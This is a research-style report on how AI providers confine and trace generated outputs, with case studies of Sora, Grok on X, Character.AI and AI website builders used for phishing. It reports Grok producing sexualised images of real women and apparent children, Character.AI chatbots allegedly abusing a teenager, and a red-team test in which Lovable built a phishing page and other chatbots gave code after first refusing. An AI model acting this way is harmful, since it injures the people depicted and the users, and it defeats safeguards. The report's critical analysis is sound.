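Some copies reached far more people than the app could have. Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, showed 404 Media an AI video of a woman proposing to a stranger on the subway. One TikTok copy had almost five million likes and no watermark, while Sora had about one million users at its peak. Tobac treated the video as Sora's, but outsiders can't easily confirm that without a watermark.

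In the exposure formula, V_out was very large for the most successful clips. If OpenAI had blocked downloads, someone could still have recorded the subway video with a phone. But most people who shared such clips probably wanted easy entertainment or advertising money and might not have bothered to do that. Blocking downloads would have helped less against a determined propagandist.

No published study appears to have counted Sora clips across TikTok, Facebook or X, or measured what share of them were deceptive. Viral examples show how much harm a leaked clip could do, but we can't use them to estimate how often clips caused harm, because people notice a video with millions of views and overlook the thousands that few people watched.

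The best available count of Sora videos covers only the app's own feed. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) recorded 3.3 million public videos in 54 days between February and April 2026, or about 61,000 a day. They wanted to estimate the environmental impact of AI video, so they did not look for copies on other platforms. Their count also omits private videos, including any that people downloaded without publishing.

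At that rate, Sora's users would have published about 22 million videos a year. Coignion and colleagues estimate that specialised video generators together make at least 6.2 billion a year, so Sora's public feed was about a third of 1% of the total. This understates Sora's share because it leaves out private clips. Still, people who wanted a fake video had many other generators to choose from. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that a rival without Sora's safeguards was bound to appear.

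### Why OpenAI closed the app

OpenAI said it was shutting down Sora because it needed to focus and demand for computing power was growing. A spokesperson told Engadget that the Sora researchers would work on simulating the physical world to help develop robots (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) added that Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it.

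Reporting from inside the company supports this account. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI moved its limited computing power to coding tools and business products because of competition from Anthropic. Reuters' sources said Sora had left other teams with fewer resources, according to Disney Tourist Blog's *Disney's Groundbreaking AI Deal Is Dead*.

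Sora's cost and falling use made it an easy product to cut. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, it was losing about $1 million a day, and its daily users had fallen from a peak of around one million to less than half that. It was therefore losing more than $2 a day for each daily user, or over $60 a month, when a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month. These numbers come from press reports, not OpenAI's accounts.

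The loss alone may not have been decisive. Summarizing the Wall Street Journal's reporting in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down*, Tangermann writes that OpenAI closed the app because it wanted the computing power for other products, not because of the bills or the copyright risk. The distinction between money and computing power makes sense, since a company with wealthy investors can cover a loss for years but can't quickly buy more processors when none are for sale.

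There is much less evidence that criticism of deepfakes caused the closure. AP reported widespread concern about nonconsensual images and realistic fakes, but did not say this concern led to the closure. The Decoder mentions copyright problems and internal worries that low-quality videos could damage OpenAI's brand. Both may have made executives less willing to defend Sora.

The scope of the closure also suggests that computing power was the reason for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that it would wind down every product that used its video models, including the developer interface and video in ChatGPT, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform*. If deepfakes on the social feed had been the main problem, OpenAI could have kept the developer interface, which already blocked videos of real people.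 In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported plans to bring Sora back, which would be surprising if OpenAI had closed it over safety.

Sora lost more than half of its daily users even though they could take their clips elsewhere. That decline is another reason not to blame Udio's small audience entirely on its ban on downloads.

### What happened to the clips

OpenAI let users export their videos and advised them to do it as soon as possible. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI said it might offer a final export period after the closure and would then permanently delete all data associated with people's use of Sora. The developer interface stayed open for another five months, until 24 September 2026.

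Like Udio's 48-hour window, the export offer was fair to users but encouraged them to move their work beyond the provider's control. OpenAI did not say whether the exports included drafts with other people's characters, which users previously could not download. If they did, the closure removed a protection that those people had relied on when they recorded their likenesses.

Copies already on TikTok, X or someone's computer were unaffected. Any C2PA record left in a file can still identify OpenAI as the source, because checking the signature doesn't require the app. A visible watermark can still show the creator's name, but the creator's profile is gone. OpenAI has not said whether it will keep its search tools and the records they need after the deletion. If it doesn't keep them, it will lose its best way to trace unmarked clips that are still circulating.

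### The Disney agreement

Disney had agreed to put its characters into this open system just over three months before OpenAI announced the closure. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a three-year licence covering more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. Disney planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and stream a selection of fans' videos on Disney+. The companies still had to negotiate the final contracts.

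Universal's agreement with Udio kept fans' songs on Udio's platform, whereas Disney's agreement with OpenAI limited what fans could make. The Disney announcement promised that fans could share their videos and did not mention any limit on downloads. The licence covered animated, masked and creature characters but no actors' faces or voices, and Disney and OpenAI both promised controls against illegal or harmful videos. A Mickey Mouse clip that spread to other platforms could still embarrass Disney, but it couldn't pass for footage of a real person.

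The agreement ended when Sora shut down. The companies never completed the deal and no money changed hands, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, a law firm's summary of an interview with one of its lawyers. The closure reportedly took Disney by surprise, and one of Reuters' sources called it "a big rug-pull". Disney said publicly that it respected OpenAI's decision to leave video generation and would keep working with other AI platforms.

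## Grok on X and Character.AI: harm that happened inside the platform

Sora's most widely seen clips spread on other companies' networks, beyond OpenAI's control. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted its pictures directly on X, a social network xAI owns. In the winter of 2025–26, X users had Grok make sexualised pictures of real women and children. The pictures harmed people without leaving the platform. On Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, the users themselves were allegedly harmed.

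Neither company strictly confined its outputs, since anyone could save a picture from X or photograph a chat. But both already had the powers a provider seeks through confinement. They ran the model, held the account records and served the outputs from their own systems.

### How the pictures spread on X

Users could mention Grok's public X account in a reply to someone's photo and ask for a change, and Grok would post the edited photo publicly. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's website in August 2025 and that requests to undress people on X increased through December. PPC Land (2026) dates the launch of Grok's image-editing feature to 29 December. Grok had already posted an "apology" for a sexualised picture of two young girls the day before.

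Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

In AI Forensics' data, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to other people's posts, so an altered picture could appear right under a woman's own photo, where her friends and followers would see it. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about a picture of herself.

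X also had a huge audience of its own, and the exposure formula gave its worst result for such a platform. With that example's invented numbers and 1,000 views inside the platform per harmful output, confinement reduces total views only if removal prevents more than 70% of the views inside. Social media posts usually get most of their views early, so X would probably have had to delete the pictures within hours or refuse to make them.

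### Three counts of the images

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online hate and disinformation, used the broadest definition.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random | 20,000 |
| Dates | 1–7 January | 29 December–8 January | 25 December–1 January |
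| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear or underwear | People in minimal attire |
| Share of images | At least 41% | About 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million | No estimate |

The Times used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and then people checked a selection. Its result fits well with the figures from AI Forensics, which found that 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, so women in minimal attire appeared in roughly 43% of its images. None of the counts measures how many images depicted real people who had not consented. The Center's definition, for example, would have included Musk's own bikini picture.

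The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000 over eleven days. Chance variation in the sample alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and even 19,000 would be a very large number for one service. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes this as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but the figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and the Center's category is not a legal one. By mid-January, Australia's online safety regulator had reviewed some reported Grok images for possible child exploitation and found that they did not meet the legal threshold (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026, *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*).

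### Why X did not act sooner

X could have stopped the pictures with existing technology. AI Forensics found that users got them with simple requests, without tricking the system. X could also have switched off image editing while it worked on better filters.

Poor preparation explains part of the delay. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual reports without assessing Grok, and that in one of them it had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

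X also treated the images as its users' responsibility. A spokesperson said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, TechSpot reported. That approach suits a website that hosts other people's images and first learns of an illegal one when somebody reports it. But xAI's own model made these images, so the company could have checked each one before anybody saw it. AI Forensics argues that a company in this position has to prevent harmful outputs as well as remove them.

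There may have been a commercial reason to wait. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said on 6 January that engagement over four days had been the highest in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. French prosecutors suspected that someone had deliberately created the controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing, according to eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. They have not proved this, and X denies wrongdoing in the French case.

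X and xAI said in a Dutch lawsuit that they had safeguards, including filters that rejected certain sensitive requests, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The filters may have screened mainly for nudity or explicit sex, which would explain how so many bikini pictures got through. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* quotes Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, as saying that adequate measures "should’ve been put in place at the outset".

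### What the restrictions achieved

On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's X account to paying users. AI Forensics found that paying users had made 22% of the images. If they had kept up their pace from the peak, they would still have made over 100,000 images a day, about three times the total for all users before Musk's post. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly but give no daily figure. Payment records make it easier to identify offenders, but AI Forensics objected that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

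X announced a more direct restriction on 14 January, saying Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that the limit applied in places where such images are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

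According to AI Forensics, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half at the end of December to below 10% on 13–14 January. Most of the drop came before or just as X announced the bikini rule, so X had probably tightened its filters already. X could make such a change for every user at once, as OpenAI could with Sora's filters.

X was less successful at removing pictures it had already published. As of 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, people could open the image through its direct web address because X had not deleted the file. To revoke an output fully, a provider has to delete every copy on its servers, including those that no page links to any more.

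The January restrictions also did not cover Grok's own app or website, where people could still make sexual content in private. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving political figures or people who appeared to be minors. People who disliked the new rules on X could therefore switch to the app or website. Nobody has published figures on how many did, and outsiders cannot count the content made there as they could count the pictures Grok posted publicly on X.

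xAI's later record is mixed. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the Grok platform. Canada's commissioner acknowledged the same month that xAI had taken steps to reduce the creation of sexualised deepfakes, and xAI promised him that it would look for problematic content itself instead of waiting for complaints, according to The American Bazaar (2026). In October The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), drawing on Reuters, described tests in which Grok still made sexualised pictures even when users said the people shown had not consented. The article does not date those tests.

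### What regulators have done

The fastest official response was to block the chatbot, which Indonesia did on 10 January and Malaysia did a day later, before X announced its bikini rule. Formal cases have taken much longer.

On 26 March, the non-profit Offlimits won an injunction in a Dutch court that barred Grok from generating and distributing nonconsensual nude images and child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. Each of three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, if it violates the order. In June, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law, but the commissioner cannot impose fines.

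French police searched X's Paris offices in February. Prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to interviews in April, but neither attended (Euronews, 2026). *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation and asked judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. The alleged offences include complicity in distributing sexual images of minors and distributing sexual deepfakes.

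Two of the most important cases remain undecided. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) has been open since 12 January. The British regulator narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet issued a provisional finding. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The EU opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle reported on 3 December that the case was still pending. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a separate inquiry in February into the use of Europeans' personal data in the images.

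Some of these laws are also based on the assumption that harm begins when content circulates. Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images because Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of generation, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. AI Forensics noted in January that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's website and app either. A provider could therefore reduce its legal exposure by moving a feature from a public feed to a private app. That would spare victims the public humiliation but still give them no say over the images.

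The EU has begun to close this gap by banning AI "nudification" tools. The ban took effect in the first week of December and applies even if no one publishes a picture. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when regulators have yet to enforce the old ones. That is a fair criticism of the EU's handling of X, but enforcing platform law more strictly would not cover services outside its scope.

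### Character.AI and harm to the user

Character.AI's users created chatbot personas, often friends, therapists or romantic partners, and held long conversations with them. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after an intense relationship with one of these personas. His mother sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had sexually and emotionally abused him, leading to his death. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that several other families also sued and that Character.AI settled the cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount. Because the company settled, those cases won't establish how far the chatbots caused the deaths.

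Confinement can't prevent this kind of harm because the person at risk is the one receiving the output. If a chatbot encourages someone to hurt themselves, the damage comes from reading the message, whether or not the reader can download or forward it. The exposure formula would count the message as a single view and score it as almost harmless.

To protect the user, a provider has to act before or during the conversation. It can control access by keeping minors off the service, filter replies before showing them, or monitor conversations for signs of a crisis and respond. A provider that serves the chat from its own computers is well placed to monitor it, but it may store conversations without anyone watching them. Logs that investigators read after a death can help a court, but they come too late to protect the user.

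Private conversations can also hide a problem from people who might have helped. Strangers could see Grok's pictures on X and complain about them, whereas parents usually see a child's chats only if the child shows them or they look at the device. Making the chats public would be worse, but a provider can't rely on outsiders to notice this kind of harm when its own checks miss it.

### The sale of Character.AI's chat records

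Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and planned to sell its assets. Washington, D.C., 39 states and a federal official who oversees bankruptcy cases asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on which user data the company could sell and on what terms. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

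On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for its app and user data. The bidder had existed for one day and offered $10 million. Character.AI wanted to keep the bidder's backers secret, but the judge made the company name them as a condition of approving the bid. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that they were Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

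Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale, saying Character.AI had promised users that it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The states counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors. The records include users' chats, IP addresses, locations and "risk scores".

Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's bankruptcy auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer will receive the brand, website, apps, AI models and user information. Disney will pay another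 $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court still has to approve both sales at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month.

Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says the records have to move with the platform so that existing users can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This is a reasonable answer for people who want to keep using the service, but the transfer also gives a new owner the private conversations of people who stopped using the app long ago.

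Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts of under-18 users, or their data, to the buyer. This is a substantial concession to the states, but it depends on the company knowing who is under 18, and the accounts of children who gave a false age may still be transferred. The company also doesn't say in the announcement what will happen to chats that adult users wrote as children, or whether it will delete the records it holds back.

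If the states' figures are right, about 19 million American accounts could still be sold. The cash price comes to about $1.30 per account, which also covers the brand, apps and models. The market value of the chats is therefore a poor measure of how much a leak or misuse could hurt the people who wrote them.

### Keeping a log without exposing everyone in it

A provider that logs every output keeps private records about all its users to trace a few. Trask and colleagues worried that an overseer with complete access could misuse it. A bankruptcy adds the risk that the overseer will change. Users who trusted Character.AI in 2024 did not choose its new owner, Smirks and Pangs, which will be able to keep their conversations. Thieves, courts and other parties to a lawsuit may also obtain a log its owner never intended to share.

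One response is to delete records quickly. If Character.AI had kept chats for only 30 days, the default for abuse-monitoring logs on OpenAI's developer platform, a buyer taking over on 31 December would have received one month of conversations instead of several years' worth. But people return to the same characters and want them to remember earlier chats, so a short limit would have damaged the service. It could also have destroyed evidence that a bereaved family needed months later. Regulators can also overrule a deletion schedule. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026.

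Another option is to keep only the account number and a fingerprint of each output. This would work fairly well for pictures like Grok's, because a victim who finds one can supply a copy to match against the fingerprint. But it works badly for a private chat, because investigators need to read the words and the only other copy may be on the user's phone. Fingerprints that recognise edited copies can reveal something about the original, so they reduce the privacy risk without eliminating it.

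If the provider holds the encryption key, the chats are safe from a thief who copies the disks, but the key would normally pass to a buyer along with the business. If only the users hold their keys, the buyer can't read the files, but the provider also can't search old chats after a complaint, and it loses much of the tracing and auditing that the log was supposed to offer.

User-held keys don't rule out all monitoring, because an ordinary chatbot has to process readable text to write its reply. The provider could check each message then, respond to any danger, and store the conversation in a form it can't reopen. It would have to rely on its automatic checks, since nobody could later review the chats for anything they missed. Alternatively, an independent trustee could hold the keys and open individual records when a court orders it. That would make a bulk sale of readable chats much harder,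 though users would have to trust the trustee.

Limits on transfer most directly address what happened to Character.AI. A promise in a privacy policy did not settle the matter because the company and the states disagreed about what the policy allowed. A clearer rule would say in advance that, if the business changes hands, the provider will delete each user's chats unless that user agrees to the transfer. The provider could first give users time to download their own copies, as OpenAI did when it closed Sora. Exporting most private chats would put few other people at risk, unlike exporting abusive deepfakes.

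## AI website builders: generated phishing sites on the provider's own servers

AI website builders turn a written description into a working website and often host it too. Two of the best known are Lovable and v0, which belongs to the web-hosting company Vercel. Criminals have used both to make phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords or card details.

OpenAI couldn't recall Sora clips once people had downloaded them, but a phishing page works only while it is online. A builder that hosts the page can therefore stop the scam by deleting the page. Deletion doesn't recover passwords that visitors have already typed in, so it is very important to delete the page quickly.

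### From request to takedown

The user describes a site, the model writes the code, and the builder publishes the result, usually on its own domain, such as lovable.app or vercel.app. In 2025 Lovable's free users could make five requests a day, each of which could produce a whole website, according to Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*. Other users could copy and adapt any free site. Paying customers could keep their projects private and use their own domain names, but Lovable still hosted the sites and could delete them.

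The builder's first chance to prevent phishing is to refuse the request. Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (2025) describes an April 2025 test in which researchers at the security company Guardio posed as an inexperienced scammer and gave ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable the same series of requests. C# Corner's *VibeScamming and Phishing* reports that Guardio scored ChatGPT 8.0 out of 10 for resistance to abuse, Claude 4.3 and Lovable 1.8. Lovable immediately made a convincing copy of Microsoft's login page and put it online. ChatGPT and Claude refused at first, then provided code that the researchers would have had to host themselves.

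The scores are old, and all three products have changed since. Lovable was the worst at refusing, but only Lovable could have taken the finished page down, which the scores don't measure. If a scammer had put Claude's code on a rented server, Anthropic could have closed the scammer's account but could not have taken down the website.

If the builder doesn't refuse, it can scan the page when the user publishes it, scan it again later, or wait for somebody to report it. It can then delete the page and ban the account. *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (De la Hoz, July 2025) describes a case that depended on a report. Okta, which manages logins for other companies, found that criminals had used Vercel's v0 to copy the sign-in pages of several brands, including one of Okta's own customers. Vercel then restricted access to the pages. Okta told Axios that it had never before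 seen criminals build the phishing site itself with generative AI, and that v0 could do it in as little as 30 seconds (*Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds*, 2025).

### How many phishing pages the builders host

Proofpoint, which filters email for companies, detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable links a month from February 2025. One campaign that month sent hundreds of thousands of messages to more than 5,000 organisations. Trend Micro, another security company, counted far fewer pages in 2025, but it included only fake "prove you are human" tests that lead to phishing sites. It found 52 on Vercel, 43 on Lovable and three on Netlify, a similar host.

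The 2026 figures are also incomplete. Kaseya's *The Vercel incident and the phishing campaigns already hiding in plain sight* reports that its email filter blocked 6,283 messages to more than 2,030 organisations between December 2025 and May 2026. The messages led to phishing pages on vercel.app, and almost all belonged to a single campaign that imitated Facebook notices. Vercel also hosts ordinary websites, and Kaseya doesn't say whether the criminals made these pages with v0. DeHarty (2026) writes in *Steal Smarter, Not Harder* that criminals' use of Vercel has grown significantly, largely because of v0.

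Phishing has grown everywhere, so AI builders can explain only part of the increase. Reported attacks rose from 1.96 million to 4.25 million in the year to April 2026, according to the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) found that phishing on free hosting accounts also grew, and it lists v0 among the reasons criminals like such accounts.

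Lovable and Vercel could settle much of this from their own records of which pages they deleted, when each page went up and which account made it. Neither appears to have published that data.

### How long the pages stay up

In its *Phishing/Fraud Report*, Lovable promises to act on confirmed violations within 24 hours and to prioritize active phishing. There are no public measurements of how well it keeps these promises.

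The best measurements of phishing-page removal come from older, drag-and-drop website builders. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh, 2022) followed 17 of these services for six months from November 2022. The researchers' software searched Twitter and Facebook for links to phishing pages, reported each page to its host, and checked every ten minutes whether it was still online. It found 31,405 phishing pages on the builders, which the researchers compared with the same number on the criminals' own domains.

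| Where the page was | Share removed | Median time to removal |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals' own domains | 77.5% | 3 hours 47 minutes |
| All 17 builders | 29% | 9 hours 43 minutes |
| Wix | 65% | 2 hours 16 minutes |
| 000webhost | 59% | 45 minutes |
| Weebly | 59% | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| Google Sites | 8% | 12 hours 22 minutes |
| WordPress | 5% | 20 hours 50 minutes |

The median times cover only the pages that were removed, so after almost ten hours only about 15% of the pages on builders had been removed. The builders had complete technical control over these pages, but phishing pages were safer from removal there than on the criminals' own domains.

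How many phishing pages a builder removed seems to have depended largely on its effort. Wix, 000webhost and Weebly hosted about half of the pages but, judging by the figures for each builder, made more than 80% of the removals. They usually answered the researchers' reports and deleted the account as well as the page. WordPress and several others never replied.

A few hours' delay in removing a phishing page can greatly reduce the number of visits prevented. Suppose that half of the people who will ever click the link do so in the first four hours, half of the rest in the next four, and so on. The four-hour figure is an assumption, not a measurement. Removing the page after 45 minutes would then prevent 88% of the visits, and removing it after 9 hours 43 minutes would prevent 19%. Removal after 24 hours, which would still meet Lovable's promise, would prevent less than 2%. These percentages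 correspond to q in the exposure formula.

Faster reporting may not help much by itself. For *INFERMAL* (2025), researchers reported 768 phishing domains to their registrars. Those domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for similar domains they didn't report. The registrars were probably learning about the domains from automatic feeds or other people's complaints. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) gives an average of 11.5 days, but it measured the time from detection until somebody cancelled the domain's registration, and a page can disappear long before that.

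Providers also have to assess the reports they receive. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for a large number of websites, used to have staff examine every phishing complaint, but the volume became unsustainable and it built an automatic system to assess them. The forum post *Vercel phishing pages impersonating BIDV bank and trademark infringement* describes a slow response. The poster had filed two complaints with Vercel about copies of a bank's website, and the pages were still online. However, only one of the five addresses in the post was on vercel.app. The others were on domains that differed from it by one letter, and Vercel could have removed those pages only if it hosted them too.

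### The borrowed trust of a familiar domain

Confinement helps scammers in one way, because a page on the provider's domain benefits from the provider's reputation. Security software often treats a new domain as suspicious. Saha Roy and colleagues found that phishing pages on builders had a median domain age of 13.7 years, because they shared the builder's domain, compared with 71 days for criminals' own domains. The pages on builders also shared the builder's security certificate, so browsers showed a padlock in the address bar. The padlock shows that the connection to that domain is encrypted, but many people take it to mean that the page is honest.

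This borrowed trust also affected software. Google's Safe Browsing list, which warns users of Chrome and other browsers about dangerous pages, flagged 18% of the phishing pages on builders, with a median delay of six hours. It flagged 74% of those on criminals' own domains, with a median delay of 51 minutes. A builder therefore can't rely on outside filters to protect visitors while it decides what to do about a page.

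Some builders host customers' sites on a separate domain from their own. Lovable's company website is on lovable.dev, for example, while its customers' sites are on lovable.app. Security software can then be stricter with customers' sites without blocking the company's. Cloudflare's *Vercel-hosted RMM abuse campaign evolves with Telegram C2 for victim filtering* recommends extra monitoring of all links to vercel.app because of the high rate of abuse. Honest customers' links may then arrive late or not at all because of what others have put on the same domain.

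As another defence, De la Hoz recommends login methods tied cryptographically to the genuine site's domain, so that users can't give a working login to a copy, however convincing it looks. Okta sells such a product, but the argument also applies to other companies' versions. These methods don't protect card numbers, which people can still type into any form.

### Rebuilding a page or moving it

A scammer who loses a page can quickly make another. According to Firstpost, attackers created new phishing sites for other technology services while Okta was still investigating the first ones. DeHarty notes that a free v0 account is easy to open, so a ban is only a minor setback. *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the same problem among fake shops in general, not just those made with AI builders. There are no public figures on how many pages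 came back after Lovable or Vercel removed them.

A takedown still hinders scammers who repost the page at a new address. Every email they have already sent contains the old link, so they have to send new ones and get them past spam filters.

In many campaigns, the page on the builder only redirected visitors to another site. Proofpoint found Lovable pages that sent them to fake Microsoft logins hosted elsewhere. Deleting the redirect page breaks the links in the emails, but the page that collects the passwords stays up, and the scammer can build a new redirect to it. Redirects are also harder to catch automatically, since a scanner may see only the harmless-looking first page. By contrast, a fake UPS site ran entirely on Lovable, from showing the form to forwarding the stolen card details. Other users could copy and adapt the site, so when Lovable removed it, scammers also lost a template.

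Scammers can also take the code elsewhere, since both Lovable and v0 let customers keep a copy. Refusing to hand over code would do little against phishing, because fake login pages are simple and, as Proofpoint points out, people could always copy the visible code of an existing website. De la Hoz also found public clones of v0 that anyone can run without Vercel. Honest customers would lose much more than scammers, because a business that couldn't take its code away would be tied to one host.

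A builder can delete a page on its own servers without a police operation, but no builder had that control in two cases reported in 2026. *Operation Fashion Weak* (Sicuranext, 2026) describes a kit that ran more than 1,000 fake shops from one server and stole almost 10,000 card details. Its operators used code written by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, and anyone with the kit can set it up again on another server. *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) reports that American authorities seized the servers, messaging bots and money of a service called Outsider Enterprise.

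Google's experience with its blogging service, Blogspot, suggests that a host can considerably reduce phishing on its own service. Providers of free subdomains accounted for more than 450,000 reported phishing names, or 24% of all attacks, in the year to April 2024, according to the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Landscape Studies*. Domain Name Wire's *Report names commonly used TLDs for phishing attacks* (2025) reported that phishing at these providers fell substantially the next year because Google reduced abuse on services such as Blogspot, although abuse of vercel.app and webflow.io rose. But the total number of phishing attacks rose slightly that year, so many of the scammers Google drove out probably moved to other hosts or bought their own domains.

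### What the builders changed

Lovable told Proofpoint that in July 2025 it had begun checking requests for signs of fraud as users typed them and scanning published projects daily. In the week Proofpoint reported its findings, Lovable also removed a group of hundreds of phishing domains, some of which its staff had already discovered. It planned to add further account checks that autumn.

Lovable later hired Guardio, which had criticized it, to scan every site users publish so that Lovable can remove malicious ones before anyone visits them. If this works, it solves the timing problem, because removing a site within seconds prevents nearly all the harm. Guardio says the scanning is preventing millions of harmful visits, but it is selling the service and doesn't explain how it reached that number.

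Vercel worked with Okta on ways for outsiders to report abuse of v0. Vercel's security chief, Ty Sbano, said the company was investing in systems and partnerships "to detect abuse quickly".

It is hard to tell how much these measures have achieved. SC Media's *Illicit activity powered by Lovable website builder abuse on the rise* reported that abuse was increasing despite Lovable's new protections. But the article relied on Proofpoint's findings, and most of the campaigns Proofpoint described took place before July 2025. In May 2026, the security company Red Access found Lovable sites imitating Bank of America, FedEx and other brands, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). This is better evidence that phishing got through, but Axios doesn't say how many sites there were or how long they had been online.

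Lovable began removing those sites, but complained that Red Access's report contained no web addresses. Asking for them was reasonable, since addresses make removal faster. But Lovable hosted every published site on its own servers and could search them for the brands Red Access had named, while an outside researcher has to find phishing pages one link at a time.

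## Secure research environments and the proposal to use them for dangerous biology

Lovable scans websites as users publish them and deletes the harmful ones. Many health researchers work under a stricter rule. They analyse patients' records on a locked system, known as a trusted research environment, and can take out only results such as tables, graphs and averages, after somebody has checked them.

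Secure research environments protect the records put into them. Their operators check outputs because a table or graph can reveal confidential information, whereas an AI provider usually worries that the output itself is harmful. But both have to decide which outputs to release. In 2026, a group of researchers proposed using secure environments for biological data that could help AI models design dangerous viruses.

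### The Five Safes

Most British environments follow the Five Safes, a framework that the Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s.

| Safe | What the operator asks | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| People | Will these researchers handle the data properly? | Training, identity checks, a contract with their employer |
| Projects | Is this a good use of the data? | A committee reviews each project |
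| Data | How much could the records reveal about a person? | Removing names and supplying only the fields the project needs |
| Settings | Could somebody take the records away? | A remote system with secure logins and no open internet connection |
| Outputs | Could the results reveal anything about a person? | A check on every file before release |

The first two are forms of access control. Confinement depends on the last two, because information can still leave a locked system if researchers can label anything as a result.

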